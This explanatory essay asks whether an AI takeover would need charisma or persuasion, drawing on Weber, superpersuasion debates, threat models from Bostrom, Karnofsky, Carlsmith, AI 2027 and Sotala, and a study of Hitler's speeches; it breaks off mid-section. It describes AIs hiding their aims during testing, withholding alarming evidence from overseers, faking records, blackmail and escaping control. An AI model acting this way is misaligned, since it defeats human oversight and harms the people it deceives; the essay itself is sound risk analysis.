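# Would an AI takeover need charisma and social persuasion?

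## What counts as a takeover, and what counts as charisma?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take that control back. In one common picture of a takeover, a machine charms its keepers, wins a mass following or talks a head of state into surrender. Some people conclude from this that an AI without personal charm could not seize power. Others find that conclusion odd, since much of the power in the world has little to do with charm. The two sides disagree partly because they often use the same words for different things.

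### Takeover, misalignment, superintelligence

By definition a takeover is permanent, so if an AI system breaks into a company's servers and its operators shut it down a few days later, that is an accident or a crime, not a takeover. A general who uses obedient AI systems to stage a coup has not brought about an AI takeover either, because a human still holds the power. An AI takeover can happen without human extinction if humans lose the ability to reverse it.

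A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The term describes only the system's goals, so a misaligned AI could be courteous and helpful for years.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Three AI Pills*, an essay on how seriously people take future AI, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warns against reading the term as omnipotence. Such a system would still face physical limits, and some things would still take time. Asking whether it needs charisma makes sense only because it has limits, since an omnipotent AI would need no particular ability. A limited AI has to rely on particular methods, any of which can fail.

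A takeover does not strictly require superintelligence. One reader, commenting on *The Three AI Pills*, argued that keeping power is the harder requirement, because AIs would have to maintain and develop a technological civilisation themselves, or employ or enslave humans to do it. If so, how AIs deal with people could matter long after they seize power.

A threat model, a term from computer security, is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, with what abilities, and by what steps. It is useful here because a writer who sets one out has to say at which step a human must cooperate, and why that human would. A route is one way an AI could gain power, such as payment, hacking or persuasion, and a single threat model may combine several.

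### Charisma in Weber and after

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines power as the likelihood that someone will get his way even when others resist, whatever that likelihood rests on. It could rest on money or a monopoly as well as on charm. Weber took the word "charisma" from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace.

Authority is narrower because it exists only where people obey commands and, at least to some degree, accept that the person giving them has a right to do so. Weber distinguishes three types of authority by why people accept it. Under legal authority, people obey a body of rules, and they obey officials only within the limits of their posts, so a tax inspector can be obeyed without being admired. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief because custom has long sanctified his position. Charismatic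 authority rests on devotion to one individual's exceptional sanctity, heroism or exemplary character, and it depends on how followers regard that individual.

In the pure form of charismatic authority, the leader has disciples instead of officials. They draw no salary, follow no career and live on gifts or booty. A leader who fails for long enough loses his authority. Weber cites the Chinese emperors, who had to do public penance after floods and droughts because such disasters cast doubt on their charisma. An AI could in principle have this kind of authority, but it would need enough people to treat it as exceptional and feel a duty to follow it.

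Weber also gives a reason to doubt that money alone would be enough. Ruling a large number of people normally takes a staff, and he holds that a staff bound to its chief only by material advantage is relatively unstable, so its members normally also need some belief in the chief's legitimacy. On this view, an AI that relied only on paying people would have an unstable hold on power. Weber allows that personal attachment and ideals may be decisive on their own in exceptional, temporary cases, and a seizure of power might be such a case. But he also notes that a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy when his guards share his interests and his subjects are helpless, although the guards still need some reason to stay. He was also writing about rulers who needed human staff, and an AI that could run copies of itself might need far fewer people.

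Later scholars complained that Weber never specified what the gift was. Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) reviewed the definitions in the research literature in *Charisma* and found that most name some unknown quality or ability, while many define charisma by its outcomes. Defining it by outcomes is circular, because a leader's charisma is supposed to explain his devoted followers, but those followers are also the evidence that he is charismatic. Applied to AI, such a definition would make the claim that an AI needs charisma to win devoted followers true by definition and therefore uninformative.

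They instead define charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". Signalling, an idea from economics, means doing something visible that serves partly to communicate. A charismatic leader justifies a mission by appeal to right and wrong, makes it vivid with metaphors and symbols, and shows conviction. Someone can be charismatic in this sense and have no influence, and the same leader can be loved by people who share the values and loathed by people who don't.

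On the signalling definition, a chatbot can already be charismatic, since it can write moral appeals and vivid metaphors on request, but how people respond to this is uncertain. The University of Lausanne's announcement of a later talk by Antonakis, *Charisma is a costly signal*, describes charisma as a skill that is difficult to emulate. If the signal impresses people because it is hard to produce, they may discount it when it comes from a machine that produces it with almost no effort. That is a guess, but experiments can test it.

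Charisma ordinarily means personal appeal that makes people follow someone out of devotion or admiration rather than for pay or from fear, which is close to Weber's definition. This meaning relies on charisma's effect on followers more than Antonakis and colleagues would like, but it separates charisma from the many other reasons people do what someone wants.

### Six ways to get a parcel delivered

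The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose work Antonakis and colleagues summarise, distinguished three kinds of power that leaders use inside organisations: threats, rewards, and a symbolic power that depends on the person and includes charisma. He thought most organisations usually cannot count on members to carry out their assignments without additional incentives. Outside an organisation, one can also give reasons, lie, or find a way to reach the goal without involving anyone else.

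Suppose a person or an AI agent is trying to get a parcel from a depot to a flat across town. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code, browse the web or make payments.

| Way | Why it works | The parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Devotion | The helper loves or admires whoever is asking | An admirer crosses town in the rain because of who asked |
| Argument | The helper accepts the reasons | A neighbour learns that the box holds medicine and the depot shuts at six, and goes |
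| Payment | The helper gets something in return | A courier takes the fee and never asks what is in the box |
| Threat | The helper fears the alternative | A driver makes the trip because a customer has threatened him with a false complaint |
| Deception | The helper is wrong about who is asking, or why | A driver adds the stop after a message that seems to come from his dispatcher |
| Bypassing people | Nobody has to agree to anything | Software books the slot and a delivery robot brings the box |

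Of these six, only devotion calls for charisma. Argument calls for persuasion in the plain sense of changing what people believe or want by communicating with them, without payment or threat. The courier needs a fee and an address, but he doesn't have to like his customer. Payment requires money, a threat requires leverage and may bring in the police, the false dispatcher's message works only until the driver calls the office, and sending a robot requires access to one.

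The boundaries between these categories are unclear. If a program alters an address in a depot's database and a human driver follows his screen, no one has persuaded him, but he is still doing the work under a false belief about who wants it done. That is closer to deception than to bypassing people. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues met the same problem in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, when they sorted 42 conversational influence techniques into seven strategies and asked 164 people in the UK about them. Participants saw persuasive techniques as low in harm and manipulative or coercive ones as high in harm, but some techniques fitted both groups.

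Deference is a variant of argument in which a person follows an adviser's recommendations without checking them, because the adviser has usually been right. The neighbour asks her phone's assistant which errand to run first, it answers "the depot", and she goes there on trust, without hearing any reasons. Like charismatic authority, deference depends on a record of success, but it doesn't require devotion. The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* remarks that many people already seem to run their lives by Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, and that the role of trusted adviser gives an AI a strong basis for persuasion. It adds that an AI that ran a company or a government very well could gain a lot of power over people without remarkable skill at pure persuasion.

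### What people mean by "superpersuasion"

Arguments about AI and influence often depend on the idea of "superpersuasion", meaning persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans. The narrow sense of the term covers only talk, while the broad sense also includes bribery, blackmail and deception. The broad sense has some support in ordinary usage. *Chapter 6: Persuasion*, from an open textbook hosted by the University of Minnesota, defines persuasion as communication intended to change other people's attitudes or behaviour, which would include a blackmail letter.

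*Levels of superpersuasion* uses the narrow sense. It ranks the levels of persuasion an AI might reach through a single text or audio channel, from below an ordinary human, through a good salesman and the most charismatic leaders in history, to something like hypnosis and finally complete control of another person's behaviour. The writer would be surprised if an AI got further than a charismatic leader who can address huge numbers of people at once and tailor the message to each. The post argues that intelligence does not remove the limits of the channel, just as a superhuman chess program that could use only half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player. It also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says "Words don't work that way" and is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

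Caplan may well be right, and his point doesn't affect the broad sense. A blackmailer's words work because of what he can do if the victim ignores them.

One commenter on *The Three AI Pills* had thought for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs. Then a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception count as well. "Oh, I was thinking about just talking talking," the commenter recalled, explaining in a follow-up that they had treated persuasion as one kind of influence among several, while others used the word for all of them. The commenter now thinks the word defeats its own purpose, because newcomers don't understand it the way specialists do.

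Another commenter in the thread, who believes in superpersuasion, defended the narrower, talk-only meaning. The commenter argued that salespeople, politicians and cult leaders already talk people into astonishing things some of the time. On this view, each of them fails with most listeners, but most listeners are susceptible to someone, so an AI that combined all their abilities would succeed with most people. The doubtful step is from "someone can persuade this person" to "one system could find the right approach every time", since success may depend largely on who is persuading, the setting and luck. Still, this is a claim about talk, so experiments in which chatbots argue with volunteers can count for or against it, but they bear very little on bribery.

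Even without the bribery, it is not obvious where persuasion ends and trade begins. *Levels of superpersuasion* observes that human persuasion often involves a quid pro quo. A car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, and an employer can offer money and status. Useful information is valuable too, so an adviser who supplies it is in a sense trading. A rough test is whether the influence lasts if the promised thing never arrives. A courier who doesn't get his fee stops delivering, while a buyer who has come to believe in electric cars goes on believing. The test fails when the conversation is itself the reward, as it may be for a lonely person who talks to an AI companion every evening and would do it a favour to keep the talks going. Whether to call that persuasion, trade or the beginnings of devotion is partly a matter of choice, so a writer who counts such cases should say how they are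 classified.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful

Three different claims go under the heading that charisma matters for an AI takeover.

The strongest claim for charisma's importance is that an AI could not take over without it. Few people say this outright, but *Levels of superpersuasion* comes close for persuasion in general when it calls superpersuasion one of few ways an AI without a body could start causing harm in the physical world. "One of few" is weaker than "the only one", and the difference matters because a single workable route without charisma would refute the claim that it is necessary. Definitions matter just as much. If "persuasion" includes bribes, threats and lies, then almost any takeover that involves people will involve persuasion, and the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute and no longer concerns charm.

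The second claim is that an AI with enough charisma, or persuasive power more broadly, could take over with nothing else. In an exchange Mowshowitz discusses, Adrien Ecoffet, an AI researcher, asked whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion and in under ten years, using existing construction technology. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer, said no, and thought it unrealistic that AI would reform the state's environmental review law and move tens of billions of dollars cleanly through its government. Mowshowitz's answer was essentially yes, if the AI were sufficiently persuasive, though it would have to take over at least the government of California along the way. If an AI is assumed to have enough persuasive power, the conclusion follows almost automatically, so the dispute is over whether any system could have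 that much and what else it would need to take over.

The third claim is only that charisma is useful, because it would make a takeover likelier or faster, or make it take fewer resources. Charisma looks this way if one treats social skill as one ability on a longer list, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did. This claim is much easier to defend than the other two, and it can be true even if both are false. A getaway car is useful to a bank robber in the same way, though some robbers escape on foot and a car doesn't open the safe.

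All three claims leave open whose charisma is in question. Mowshowitz points out that an AI that needs a human presence could acquire one, at worst by having a person wear an earpiece and follow its instructions. That person would be a human proxy, someone who acts publicly on an AI's behalf, knowingly or not. A takeover might then depend on a charismatic proxy even if the AI itself had no personal appeal, and the AI would have to acquire that proxy in one of the six ways.

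## Do threat models actually assume a persuasive AI?

Some critics say warnings about AI takeover depend on a machine that can talk anyone into anything. That image comes partly from the AI-box experiments, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, began in 2002. Several threat models are explicit enough to check whether they assume such a machine.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the field's vocabulary. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined power-seeking AI in a 2021 report. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. The introductory website AISafety.info has an article called "AI can win a conflict against us". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a takeover with specific dates. The *International AI Safety Report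 2026* reviews the evidence for policymakers.

| Text | What persuasion does in it | What is left without persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Helps the AI escape, win support and steer people | Five other "superpowers", including hacking as a second way to escape |
| Karnofsky | Recruits some of the AIs' human allies | Threats, deals, falsified records, weapons that AIs already operate |
| Carlsmith | Secures human labour and wider social influence | Payment, coercion, hacking, automated factories |
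| AISafety.info | One of seven items on a list, and the item includes payment | Wealth, hacking, self-copying, new technology |
| *AI 2027* | Wins the AI more autonomy at almost every stage | An open coup, which would be riskier for the AI |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One of several abilities relevant to losing control | Unsettled, because experts disagree about which combination is needed |

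None of the six makes charm a requirement. They differ a good deal in how much they need people to agree to things.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's list is the likeliest origin of the idea that theorists expect a master manipulator. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives the six superpowers and their uses:

- intelligence amplification, with which the AI improves its own mind
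- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for escaping human control, gaining support and getting people to act as the AI wishes
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and also for escaping
- technology research, for military force, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI with the social manipulation superpower would outdo every advertiser, diplomat and politician put together. *Online Influence Campaigns*, a 2025 paper on manipulation, cites his analysis for the view that a superintelligence would probably develop unforeseen skills for manipulating the human psyche. The critics are therefore right that Bostrom describes a persuasive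 AI, but social manipulation is one of six superpowers in his account.

His takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that depends on them and becomes steadily more useful in improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI takes over most of that work, its intelligence rises rapidly, and it may acquire whichever superpowers it lacked. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a long-term plan that can survive setbacks, hides its aims behind friendly behaviour, and escapes its developers' control if the plan requires it. In the overt implementation phase, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing humans first to remove opposition.

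People's opinions of the AI matter mostly in the third phase. Even then, pretending to be nice takes less social skill than winning people's devotion, because a keeper who finds the AI dull but dependable is still fooled. By the fourth phase, the AI needs nobody's consent. Bostrom also thinks a strong ability in one narrow field could produce others, so an AI that is very good at AI research might build its own social skills before it needs them. On that view, a seed AI's lack of social skills would offer little reassurance.

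The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized a different part of the argument in his review of the book. Bostrom infers that a large gain in intelligence would bring a similarly large gain in power, because a modest increase in brain size and complexity did so for humans. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, all six superpowers are in doubt, and removing persuasion from the list would neither weaken nor strengthen his objection.

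### Numbers, allies and hired hands

Karnofsky supposes AIs with roughly human abilities rather than superpowers, and asks how many there would be. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same machines to run many copies. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that these AIs coordinate against humanity.

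Humans could attack or switch off the data centres the AIs run on, so the AIs need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they can safely run servers, build factories and make weapons. They might recruit people to rent it for them, through manipulation, deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. They might instead find security holes in a company's servers and fake the records, so that a server farm seems to be earning money for its owners while the AIs use it for themselves. Or they might already operate enough military equipment to defend a piece of territory.

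Persuasion helps with the first of these methods and has little to do with the other two. Human allies are useful mainly because the headquarters would be human property on paper, and so harder for the authorities to spot. A landlord who only wants the rent would serve that purpose. Karnofsky also says that by "defeat" he means humans could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, not subtly manipulated. His assumption that the AIs would coordinate most needs defending. If AIs belonging to different companies did not cooperate against humans, the hundreds of millions of AIs would be split among rival camps, and some might fight on the human side.

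Carlsmith is more guarded about whether any of this would succeed. He considers eleven factors that could help or hinder an AI seeking power, including secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated infrastructure and destructive capacity. Two of the eleven directly concern getting people to do things. An AI could get people to work for it by paying them, promising them wealth or health, persuading them or coercing them. It could also gain broader social influence by lobbying, manipulating political debate, sowing mistrust or backing particular candidates, companies or dictators. How much it would need people depends on how widespread robots and automated factories are by then. He also allows that its main route to power might be largely peaceful, through selling goods and services that people want.

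He insists that a system seeking power would find it hard to get. Its success would depend on how well its hacking or manipulation worked against the defences of its own time, which other AIs may have strengthened. Outperforming the best individual workers is also easier than outperforming the best organisations with the best tools.

Persuasion also appears earlier in Carlsmith's account, before the AI has any power. An AI with long-term goals has a reason to want to be deployed, because deployment brings influence. It therefore has a reason to behave well in testing and persuade its makers that its goals match theirs, which is also deception if the goals don't match. The evidence it offers them is a record of good behaviour and useful work. Charm might help, but an AI with no discernible personality would do most of the persuading by passing every test.

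AISafety.info uses "persuasion" broadly, so its article could easily be misread as assuming that a takeover needs charisma. It lists "superhuman persuasive skills" among the things a superintelligence could use, but says the most straightforward way to persuade people is to pay them. It then describes using psychological models of particular individuals for deception, fraud, argument, intimidation and, last on the list, charm. The other methods it lists are building wealth (the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin is the example), hacking, copying itself onto other computers, developing superweapons, combining all these in one strategy, and doing things nobody has thought of.

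An AI might also need human help to build superweapons. To make a bioweapon, it would need access to a laboratory, either through robots or through people it had employed or otherwise persuaded. An AI without persuasive skill could still do this as long as it could pay a technician, so this entry requires physical labor rather than persuasion, even though it is the one that most seems to require persuasion.

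### *AI 2027* and its superhuman lobbyist

Persuasion plays a far larger role in *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, racing a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the race continues, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

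Agent-5 then has to win autonomy. It makes sure the committee gets reassuring evidence and no alarming evidence. It shows the committee prototypes and promises to speed up weapons research and lobby the government for the company. By December 2027 it is talking to powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders through charismatic video avatars. It slants its advice, arranges favours between politicians and perhaps blackmails an official who won't cooperate. Later it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. The two countries' AIs then strike a secret bargain, and a robot economy outgrows the human one. In mid-2030 the AI that now runs both sides kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

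In a note on superpersuasion, *AI 2027* does not claim that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. The scenario leaves that ability out because of uncertainty about whether it would work on a typical person. The note adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist.

The claim that Agent-5 needs no more charm than a typical lobbyist is convincing. The committee had decided months earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and the Chinese project was only a few months behind, so Agent-5 just had to encourage people to continue what they already wanted to do. But Agent-5 would have much more influence than a lobbyist with the same charm, because it gives better advice than any human, has learned from the company's internal messages and emails, and talks to most of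 the senior people in government at once.

Affection also plays a part in the story. For senior officials, losing Agent-5 would feel partly like being abandoned by a best friend, and even suspicious people mellow after long talks with something "so darn lovable and wise". This is close to devotion in Weber's sense, though the plot does not depend on it. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup as early as December 2027, but it lobbies instead because humans could probably still shut it down. Persuasion therefore lowers the risk for the AI, but the scenario does not treat it as the only way to win. However, Agent-5 could stage a coup only because the committee has already trusted it with so much.

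At least one threat model does centre on persuasion. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, has a page titled *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, which describes an AI that relies on communication, social engineering and long-term planning. The page presents this as one of many ways a takeover might happen.

### Official assessments and company rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not lay out a takeover scenario, so its position on persuasion is hard to determine. It lists persuasion among the abilities relevant to loss of control, and it also discusses deception, agentic abilities and the automation of AI research. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. The report identifies the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence. It also warns that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which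 would make even an agreed danger threshold hard to apply. The report therefore does not support the claim that persuasion is necessary or the claim that it is superfluous.

The report is firmer about present systems, which it judged in February 2026 to pose no immediate risk of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, relied on that report to reach a similar conclusion, that evidence of abilities that undermine control is growing but current abilities are still insufficient for humans to lose control. The Consensus defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, which is close to takeover. It adds that humans could cause this by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. In that case the AI doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the people who release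 it have their own reasons for doing so.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April, OpenAI dropped it from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it tests its models for severe dangers. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. These decisions are poor evidence of whether either company thinks persuasion matters for an AI takeover, because people can misuse a persuasive model, for instance to swing an election, without any AI seeking power.

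### Alternatives and chains

Showing that superpersuasion is impossible would refute a threat model that requires it, but would only lower the probability of disaster in a model where it is one of several possible causes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the first kind of model conjunctive and the second disjunctive. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the disaster can be no more probable than the least probable of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them.

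Real cases mix conjunctive and disjunctive structures. The entry's example is a disaster that happens if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is. Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive overall because it requires that people can build such systems and have reason to deploy them, that some of the systems seek power in unintended ways, and that human attempts at correction fail. But he lists alternatives within the later steps, and persuasion is one of them. Ruling out persuasion would lower his estimate for a step without removing the step.

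The Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala has worked this out most fully. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, was answering people who said that AI risk depends on a string of events, each of which has to occur: the AI escapes, then grows powerful, then does so quickly and undetected. He replied that there are several pathways, that each could be sufficient by itself, and that blocking one is therefore not enough. He describes four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

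- Hardware may outpace software, so that the first program for general intelligence can run in thousands or millions of copies.
- Machines may design ever faster machines.
- An AI may design a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still.
- Society may hand over more and more work to machines because they are cheaper and better at it.

None of the four depends on an AI persuading anybody.

Two years later he did include persuasion, as one option among several. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) argues that an AI need not be superintelligent in every domain if it has certain "crucial capabilities". His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expects there are others. He also lists social manipulation as a way for an AI to escape confinement, along with exploiting technical weaknesses. The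 AI may not need to escape, because its owners may release it for profit, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they trust it. They may also keep it confined and obey its advice.

One of the example scenarios in Sotala's book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* also involves no deception. In this scenario, the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals turn functions over to AIs until they depend on them. They know that this is risky, but it makes money and the AIs are good at giving people what they want. The publisher's summary describes the chapter's general idea as many ways for things to go wrong, "any one of which could lead to disaster".

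Even where manipulation matters, an AI may not need a mass following. The 2025 paper on influence campaigns also cites Sotala's point that an AI could do catastrophic damage by manipulating a few people in positions of power.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the structure matters. Suppose an AI has three independent routes to power (persuasion, payment and hacking), each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 27.1%. Without persuasion, that chance falls to 19%, a reduction of less than a third.

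Treating the routes as independent overstates the chance that at least one works, because routes tend to share steps. Suppose all three first require the AI to escape its developers' supervision, which has probability 0.3, and that each route then succeeds one time in three. Each route still has a 10% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.3 × (1 − 8/27), or 21.1%. Without the persuasion route, it is 0.3 × (1 − 4/9), or 16.7%.

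The AI may also use persuasion to get past the shared step. If its chance of getting past fell from 0.3 to 0.15 without persuasion, the final figure would be 8.3%. If persuasion were the only way past, the final figure would be zero.

| Structure (invented numbers) | With persuasion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent routes | 27.1% | 19% |
| Three routes after a shared step | 21.1% | 16.7% |
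| The same, and the shared step is half as likely without persuasion | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| The same, and only persuasion gets past the shared step | 21.1% | 0% |
| Three required steps, independent, at 10% each | 0.1% | 0% |

To show that a takeover needs persuasion, a critic has to find a step that every route shares and that only persuasion can pass. The best candidate in these texts is the period when an AI is still weak enough for humans to shut it down. Bostrom's AI pretends to be nice during that time, Karnofsky's AIs mostly behave themselves, Carlsmith's have a reason to pass their tests, and Agent-5 keeps alarming evidence from its overseers. All four cases involve concealment, which doesn't depend on charisma. An embezzler can avoid detection by keeping tidy accounts, whether or not his colleagues like him. Sotala's gradual takeover suggests that even concealment may be unnecessary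 if people knowingly hand over control.

Counting routes can also mislead in the other direction. Ten independent routes with a 0.1% chance each add up to only about 1%, so a long list is weak evidence of danger unless some of the routes are plausible on their own. An entry like "things nobody has thought of" can't be assessed. Something that makes one route fail, such as developers giving their AI the goals they intended, may well make all of them fail.

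## Have humans who seized power done it by charisma?

The best argument that a takeover needs charisma comes from history. James Fodor, a student from Melbourne who organises in the effective altruism movement, made it in response to takeover scenarios by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Cotra. He says most scenarios have the AI recruit humans for physical work because robots still have poor fine motor control. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler got huge numbers of people to carry out their orders, and he thinks they owed this less to intellect than to personal presence, oratory, skill with people and their own feats. He finds it much less clear how an AI that communicates by text or video could inspire such loyalty.

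He considers two ways round the problem. The AI could work through a front man, but it would then depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. It could also rely on bribes and threats, but he says successful leaders have mainly used other methods, so an AI limited to these would be at a significant disadvantage, and governments can freeze its money. He adds that an AI would struggle to become as powerful as Vladimir Putin, and that even Putin has trouble imposing his will on his own people and his neighbours. He complains that people who write takeover scenarios skip over these obstacles, though he doesn't call any of them insurmountable.

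One reader replied that many people have ruled from behind the throne, often with no official title, because the people who did have titles were loyal to them. Some lost power when the titled people rebelled, but others never faced a rebellion. The Hōjō family, for example, governed Japan for over a century, until 1333, as regents for shoguns who nominally served an emperor. The Hōjō made the decisions even though the shogun and the emperor had the prestige. But the family also had land, marriage ties and armed retainers. An AI ruling through a president would need some comparable hold on him, and the reader does not explain what it would be.

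The same reader thought an AI with enough charisma might not need a front man, since it could rule over "a group of Blake Lemoines". Lemoine was a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. His case shows that text alone can inspire strong attachment in at least one person, but it is weak evidence that an AI could win over an army.

Another problem with Fodor's examples is that he chose leaders already famous for their charisma. To find out whether charisma is necessary, we also have to look at dull people who succeeded. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. By the end of the decade he had defeated Trotsky, a much better speaker. Most of the mass adulation of Stalin came later, when he controlled the newspapers.

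Even the chosen examples are mixed. When Napoleon seized power in 1799, his speech to the lower chamber of parliament went so badly that deputies mobbed him. His brother Lucien, who presided over the chamber, then persuaded the soldiers outside to clear the hall. Napoleon's fame as a general was a large part of why the plotters wanted him, so charisma did matter, but the coup also needed Lucien's office and armed soldiers. Genghis Khan's followers shared in the plunder, and cities that resisted him risked massacre. Hitler is the strongest case for the power of charisma, and the one researchers have measured most carefully.

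### Hitler's speeches

In November 1923, Hitler tried to overthrow the government by force in Munich and failed. After his release from prison, he rebuilt the Nazi Party to win elections instead. German state governments took his oratory seriously enough to ban him from speaking in public. While the bans lasted, attendance at party meetings fell and the party did badly in state elections. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. The Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in the national election of 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932.

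To test whether Hitler's speeches caused his rise, Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, traced 455 of his public appearances between March 1927 and the election of 5 March 1933. They estimate that total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting people once for each appearance they attended. The smallest crowd they record was 400 people in a gym, and the largest was about 100,000 at a sports field in Hamburg.

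The difficulty is that Hitler's staff did not choose towns at random. They favoured places with many voters and, from 1932, places near an airfield, because he had begun to campaign by plane. If the Nazis then did unusually well or badly in those places, the reason might be the kind of place and have nothing to do with the speech. Selb and Munzert dealt with this in two steps:

1. They estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties and towns was to get a visit, using the size of its electorate, how close the party was to winning or losing a seat there, its distance from an airfield, earlier visits by Hitler, visits by Joseph Goebbels and other factors. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and dropped the counties that had no good match.
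2. They compared how much the vote changed in the two counties of each pair. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

Some invented numbers illustrate the second step. Suppose the Nazi vote rose from 3% to 16% in a county Hitler visited, and from 4% to 16% in its unvisited twin. The first county gained 13 points and the second gained 12. The twin's gain is roughly what the visited county would have gained without a speech, so the estimated effect of the speech is one point.

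Selb and Munzert counted a county as visited if its centre was within ten kilometres of a speech. They left out places between ten and twenty kilometres from a speech, because people there might have travelled to hear Hitler or talked to someone who had. They measured votes as a share of all eligible voters.

| Election | Circumstances | Estimated effect of a visit on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
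| September 1930 | 84 appearances since the 1928 election | About zero, but turnout was 2.4 points lower |
| April 1932, presidential runoff | 21 appearances in a six-day campaign | Positive |
| July 1932 | The party's best result in a free election | Negative |
| November 1932 | The party lost votes | About zero |
| March 1933 | Hitler was already chancellor | About zero |

Most of the estimates lay within one point of zero, and hardly any differed from zero by more than chance could explain. The lower turnout in 1930 seems to have hurt the Communists. Selb and Munzert suggest that Nazi violence around the events frightened opponents into staying home, which would be an effect of intimidation rather than charisma.

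The exception was the presidential runoff. President Hindenburg, who had won 49.5% in the first round to Hitler's 30.1%, limited the second campaign to six days by decree and barely campaigned himself. Hitler flew around the country, speaking up to five times a day, and gained more than two million votes between the rounds. His appearances won some of those votes, but far too few to change the result. This is also one of the two elections for which Selb and Munzert could not check that the places he visited and the places he didn't had followed similar voting trends beforehand, because Hitler had not run for president before.

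Further tests checked for effects that the main analysis might have missed. Places that Hitler visited three or more times did not respond differently from places he visited once, and big crowds did not produce bigger gains than small ones. In the 1930 data, which are available for individual municipalities, the Nazi vote seems to have risen slightly near the venues, but the gain faded with distance.

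The study compares places with each other, so it can't detect an effect that was equally strong everywhere. A villager who never saw Hitler might have voted Nazi because of what he had heard about him, and the study would miss that. Selb and Munzert think such national effects were limited, because radio was mostly hostile to Hitler before 1933 and the party's own national newspaper sold few copies. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a national reputation that spread by word of mouth. The study is strong evidence that one more speech by Hitler rarely won many votes where he gave it, but much weaker evidence about what the party would have achieved under a less compelling leader.

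Earlier studies of local Nazi events, which Selb and Munzert review, found larger effects. In one, the party gained more in Hessian communities where it held more events. But Selb and Munzert checked that study's data and found that Hitler had not appeared in any of those communities during the period, so his presence can't explain the gains. The Hessian study was also less able to rule out that the party held more meetings where it was already growing.

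### Marches and broadcasts

Other research finds that propaganda did work. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) studied two Nazi marches through Hamburg on 17 and 20 April 1932, in which about 13,000 people took part. They reconstructed the routes from police records and compared votes across 622 precincts in six elections. The Nazi vote rose by almost two percentage points more along the route than in the least exposed areas.

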